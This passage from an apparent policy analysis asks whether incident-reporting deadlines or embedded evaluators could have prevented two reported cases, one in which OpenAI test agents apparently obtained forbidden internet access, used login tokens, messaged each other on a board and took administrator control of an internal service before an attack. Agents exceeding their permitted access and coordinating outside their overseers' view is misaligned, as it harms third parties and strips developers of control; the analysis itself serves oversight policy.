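| Forbidden internet access, late May | By 3 June | By 15 June |
| The agents' message board, 27 June | 30 June | 12 July, during the attack |
| Administrator control of an internal service, 5 July | 8 July | 20 July, the day OpenAI found out about the attack |

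With a 72-hour deadline, a regulator would have had all three reports before the attack, the first more than five weeks earlier. With California's 15-day deadline, only the May report would have arrived in time. But the regulator would also have needed someone to read the reports within days and the power to demand a pause. Even a 72-hour report on the events of 5 July would have arrived a day after OpenAI resumed its tests. The best chance of preventing the attack would have been for an official who had seen the two earlier reports to tell OpenAI to ask before restarting anything. Hugging Face might also have had a warning if OpenAI knew in May that its agents were using the site's login tokens, but OpenAI hasn't said when it found out.

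In the Medicare case, the effect of a reporting rule depends on when the developer noticed the activity. If it noticed on 18 June, a report would have been due on 21 June, 81 days before the Australian government learned of the case. If it noticed only when it searched old records in September, the rule would have made almost no difference. An American rule would also have sent the report to state officials in California or New York, so the Australian government would have benefited only from the duty to warn victims.

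Embedded evaluators would have had a real chance of helping at OpenAI, because people there who knew about the message board didn't get the information to those in charge. An evaluator who worked in the office, had access to Slack and played no part in running the tests might have asked on 27 June why agents were writing to one another, and gone to a senior manager when the on-call staff let the run continue. Evaluators would need a way to alert the company's leadership, and preferably a regulator, the same day, not just the right to publish a report weeks later.

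The terms OpenAI agreed to in November would probably not have been enough. METR is to study the company's largest training run, and Apollo will see selected models. A research prototype that few staff used, running in a hacking test with some safeguards off, could easily have fallen outside both arrangements.

In the Medicare case, an evaluator would have been unlikely to find the right transcript by chance, since a large developer may have hundreds of millions of them. But an evaluator could have asked in the spring whether the developer searched its records for cases like this, and how often. Anthropic, for one, didn't start searching until late July.
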